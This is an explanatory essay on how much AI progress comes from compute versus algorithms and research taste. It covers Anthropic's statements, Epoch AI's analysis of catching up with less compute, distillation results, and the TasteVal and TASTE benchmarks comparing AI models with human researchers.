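Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder, wrote the same day that people tend to overestimate the compute behind Claude, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) reports that he credited much of the recent improvement to training methods that achieve more with the same or less compute.

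backslashN (2026) wrote in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for exceptions, and that Anthropic's strongest models, such as Fable, may well have used more.

Kaplan describes compute as possibly the most important resource for AI research. A lab uses most of its research compute on experiments, which help it find better algorithms. It may run an enormous number of them before a modest final training run.

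Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula for this, which he takes from Ryan Greenblatt:

speed of progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour here includes work by AI models as well as by people. With the same labour, a lab with a tenth of the compute would progress at 35 per cent of the speed, and it would need 6.6 times as much labour to make up the difference. These numbers are only illustrative, because the exponents are assumptions. The formula is close to the product of compute and direction that both sides of the 2023 discussion had agreed on.

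Even people with inside access struggle to separate the two inputs. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Tadepalli, METR attributed 80 per cent of the past year's acceleration to AI itself. He puts the share below half, arguing that Anthropic would have bought more research compute to keep its faster workers supplied. Readers can't easily settle this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

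Kaplan's account seems to contradict the finding that compute explains 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier. This is partly because Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models, and their data end in March 2025. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models that predicted text about equally well after the first stage of training. GPT-4o scored 127 on a general capability index and o3 scored 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. When Mertens and colleagues added ten reasoning models to their sample, scale explained less of the progress at the frontier but remained the largest factor.

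The split between algorithms and compute also depends on which model an analyst uses as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models gains about 63 per cent a year in efficiency relative to an LSTM, while its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two. The gain over the LSTM keeps growing with model size even if no one discovers anything new, so an analyst could correctly credit it to either the transformer or the extra chips.

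Some real disagreement probably remains. If outsiders overestimated the compute of earlier closed models, as they did with Claude, then Mertens and colleagues attributed gains to compute that came from better methods.

Progress can also change speed suddenly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined figures OpenAI had published for 13 of its models since GPT-3.5. The models' error in predicting text from a fixed collection fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, then by 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Either a few important discoveries or a much larger training run could produce a jump like this, and the curve alone isn't enough to determine which did.

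### Catching up with a tenth of the compute

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. In April 2026, Epoch AI asked whether a lab can make up for having a tenth of its rivals' compute.

Epoch AI mainly argues that efficiency closes a gap between labs only if it helps the poorer lab more. A tenfold gap stays tenfold if a new method makes both labs twice as efficient. A shortage of compute encourages risky ideas that might save a lot of it, and a failed experiment wastes less compute when training runs are small. Epoch AI cites DeepSeek's efficiency methods as an example of good research taste under such pressure. But rich labs can run more tests, gain more from discoveries like the transformer, and pay researchers more. New researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost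 of living.

Labs can copy a rival's methods very quickly, as the reproductions of AlphaFold 2 and o1 suggest. Epoch AI's author had heard by word of mouth that Anthropic built its own reasoning model within about two weeks of o1's announcement. But a lab that knows a method exists still has to get it to run well, and even MiniMax and Z.ai used most of their research compute on experiments.

Distillation more clearly helps the poorer lab, because a leading lab has no stronger model to learn from. It also takes little data. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples for R1 come to about 4 billion tokens, a tiny fraction of a large model's pretraining data. When developers trained smaller models on R1's output, the results depended on the model's size and the subject.

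| Model | Mathematics problems (MATH) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|
| R1, 37 billion active parameters | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Copy with 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Copy with 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Copy with 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

A small model distilled from a larger one can keep most of the larger model's skill at mathematics but loses much of its ability in science. Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a lab get broadly similar abilities with several times less compute, which narrows a tenfold compute gap without closing it. A leading lab can also keep its best model private, which stops rivals from training on that model's answers. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's published curve includes three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, the last much stronger than Fable 5.2.

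Epoch AI concludes that labs with a tenth of the compute probably can't compete fully at the frontier, but doesn't rule it out if somebody makes another discovery as large as reasoning models. Judging by Kaplan's figures, the final training run seems to be less of an obstacle than everything a lab has to learn first. If 10²⁶ operations are enough for a model near the frontier, many companies could afford the run once they knew how to use the compute. backslashN drew the same conclusion and found it somewhat alarming, because several proposals for controlling AI rely on only a few groups having enough chips.

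### Measuring research taste

The most direct way to test whether choosing experiments well matters is to give several researchers the same problem and the same hardware. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) did this in *TasteVal* with eight new AI research problems, such as choosing training data and making a model resist misuse. They kept the details secret so that no model could learn the answers beforehand.

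Each participant, human or AI, only described experiments and interpreted the results. A separate AI model, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code and ran it on one H100 chip, so participants' programming skill made little difference. Each participant had 40 hours of chip time and could run one experiment at a time. They saw a score on practice data after each experiment, but their final score came from data held back until the end.

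Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. They paid each expert to read about the subject for 4 to 16 hours before starting, and didn't let them use AI to plan experiments. They had at least two experts try each problem and compared the AI models with the best attempt. If that expert took 40 hours of chip time to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model was twice as efficient.

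| Participant | Efficiency relative to the best expert attempt |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 |
| o1 | 0.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 |
| Best expert attempt | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.3 |

The best expert attempt needed only about 7 per cent of the compute that o1 used to reach the same result. Under the lottery model, everyone in the table should have done about equally well, because they all had the same chip and the same programmer. In this setting at least, the choice of experiments can have as much effect as more than ten times the hardware. The estimate for Opus 5.5 is uncertain, with a 95 per cent range from 1.15 to 4.37, because a model's efficiency varied greatly between problems.

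The 2.3 figure doesn't measure how much the human experts differed from one another, which matters most for the dispute about labs. It compares Opus 5.5 with only the best expert on each problem, out of three on average. If three equally skilled people differ only by luck, the best of them will still, on average, score 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. The human result therefore includes some good luck, whereas each model's figure averages six attempts per problem, so Opus 5.5 probably beat a typical expert by more than 2.3 times. Separating skill from luck among the experts would require giving each of them several attempts too.

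Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much luck affects the results of single experiments. They repeated 24 experiments nine times each, changing only the random starting point of the training. From the variation, they calculated that even a perfect forecaster would miss an experiment's score by about a fifth of the usual change from one experiment to the next. Someone who guessed that the score would stay the same would miss by about three fifths. So luck caused a fair amount of the variation in scores, but much of that variation was predictable in principle. The best models' forecasts were about halfway between the simple guess and the perfect forecast in accuracy.

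The strongest experts were better than the models at allowing for luck. They measured the random variation in their first experiment and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to luck. A lab that mistakes luck for progress will build its next experiments on a method that doesn't work, so research taste includes knowing how much results vary by chance.

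TasteVal gives a quick, reliable score after every experiment, which few frontier projects can offer. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few problems the drop could be chance. They also checked 540 of the models' final entries and found none with a component that was new to the literature. The experts invented nothing new either, and 72 per cent of their entries combined existing methods. TasteVal therefore measures skill at improving on known ideas, which DeepSeek needed for V3, rather than at inventing something as new as the transformer.

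Labs can now also buy some of this skill. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, and Opus 5.0 chose experiments better when it had more compute for reasoning. In future, differences between labs' results may therefore depend less on human taste and more on access to the best models.

### Choosing what to work on

TasteVal gives everyone a problem to work on, but a lab first has to decide which problems to use its compute on. In August 2026 Baig, Joren and Benton introduced TASTE, which tests whether models judge proposals for AI safety research the way experienced researchers do. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and researchers rated them. The test has 92 pairs of proposals, and a model has to pick the one in each pair that the researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that other human researchers would agree with those preferences 77 per cent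 of the time, while the best model agreed 60 per cent of the time.

Before the researchers discussed their ratings, they agreed with each other's preferences only 53 per cent of the time, barely above chance. Agreement rose to 68 per cent after the raters had talked and the team had kept only the judgements they felt sure about. If experts often disagree about which project is better, a lab's choice of the right direction seems to owe a good deal to luck.

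But agreement is a poor measure of whether anybody is right. The proposals all came from the same model, so many pairs may have been nearly equal in quality. A few researchers with unusually good judgement would also often disagree with everyone else, as OpenAI's did about scaling in 2020. TASTE can't identify such people, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked.

Researchers can be skilled even when their agreement is low. Suppose every pair has a right answer and each researcher independently finds it 62 per cent of the time. Two researchers will then agree in only 53 per cent of cases. Such a researcher would make about 12 more good choices in 100 than somebody tossing a coin, but the coin would do at least as well 54 per cent of the time if there were only three choices.
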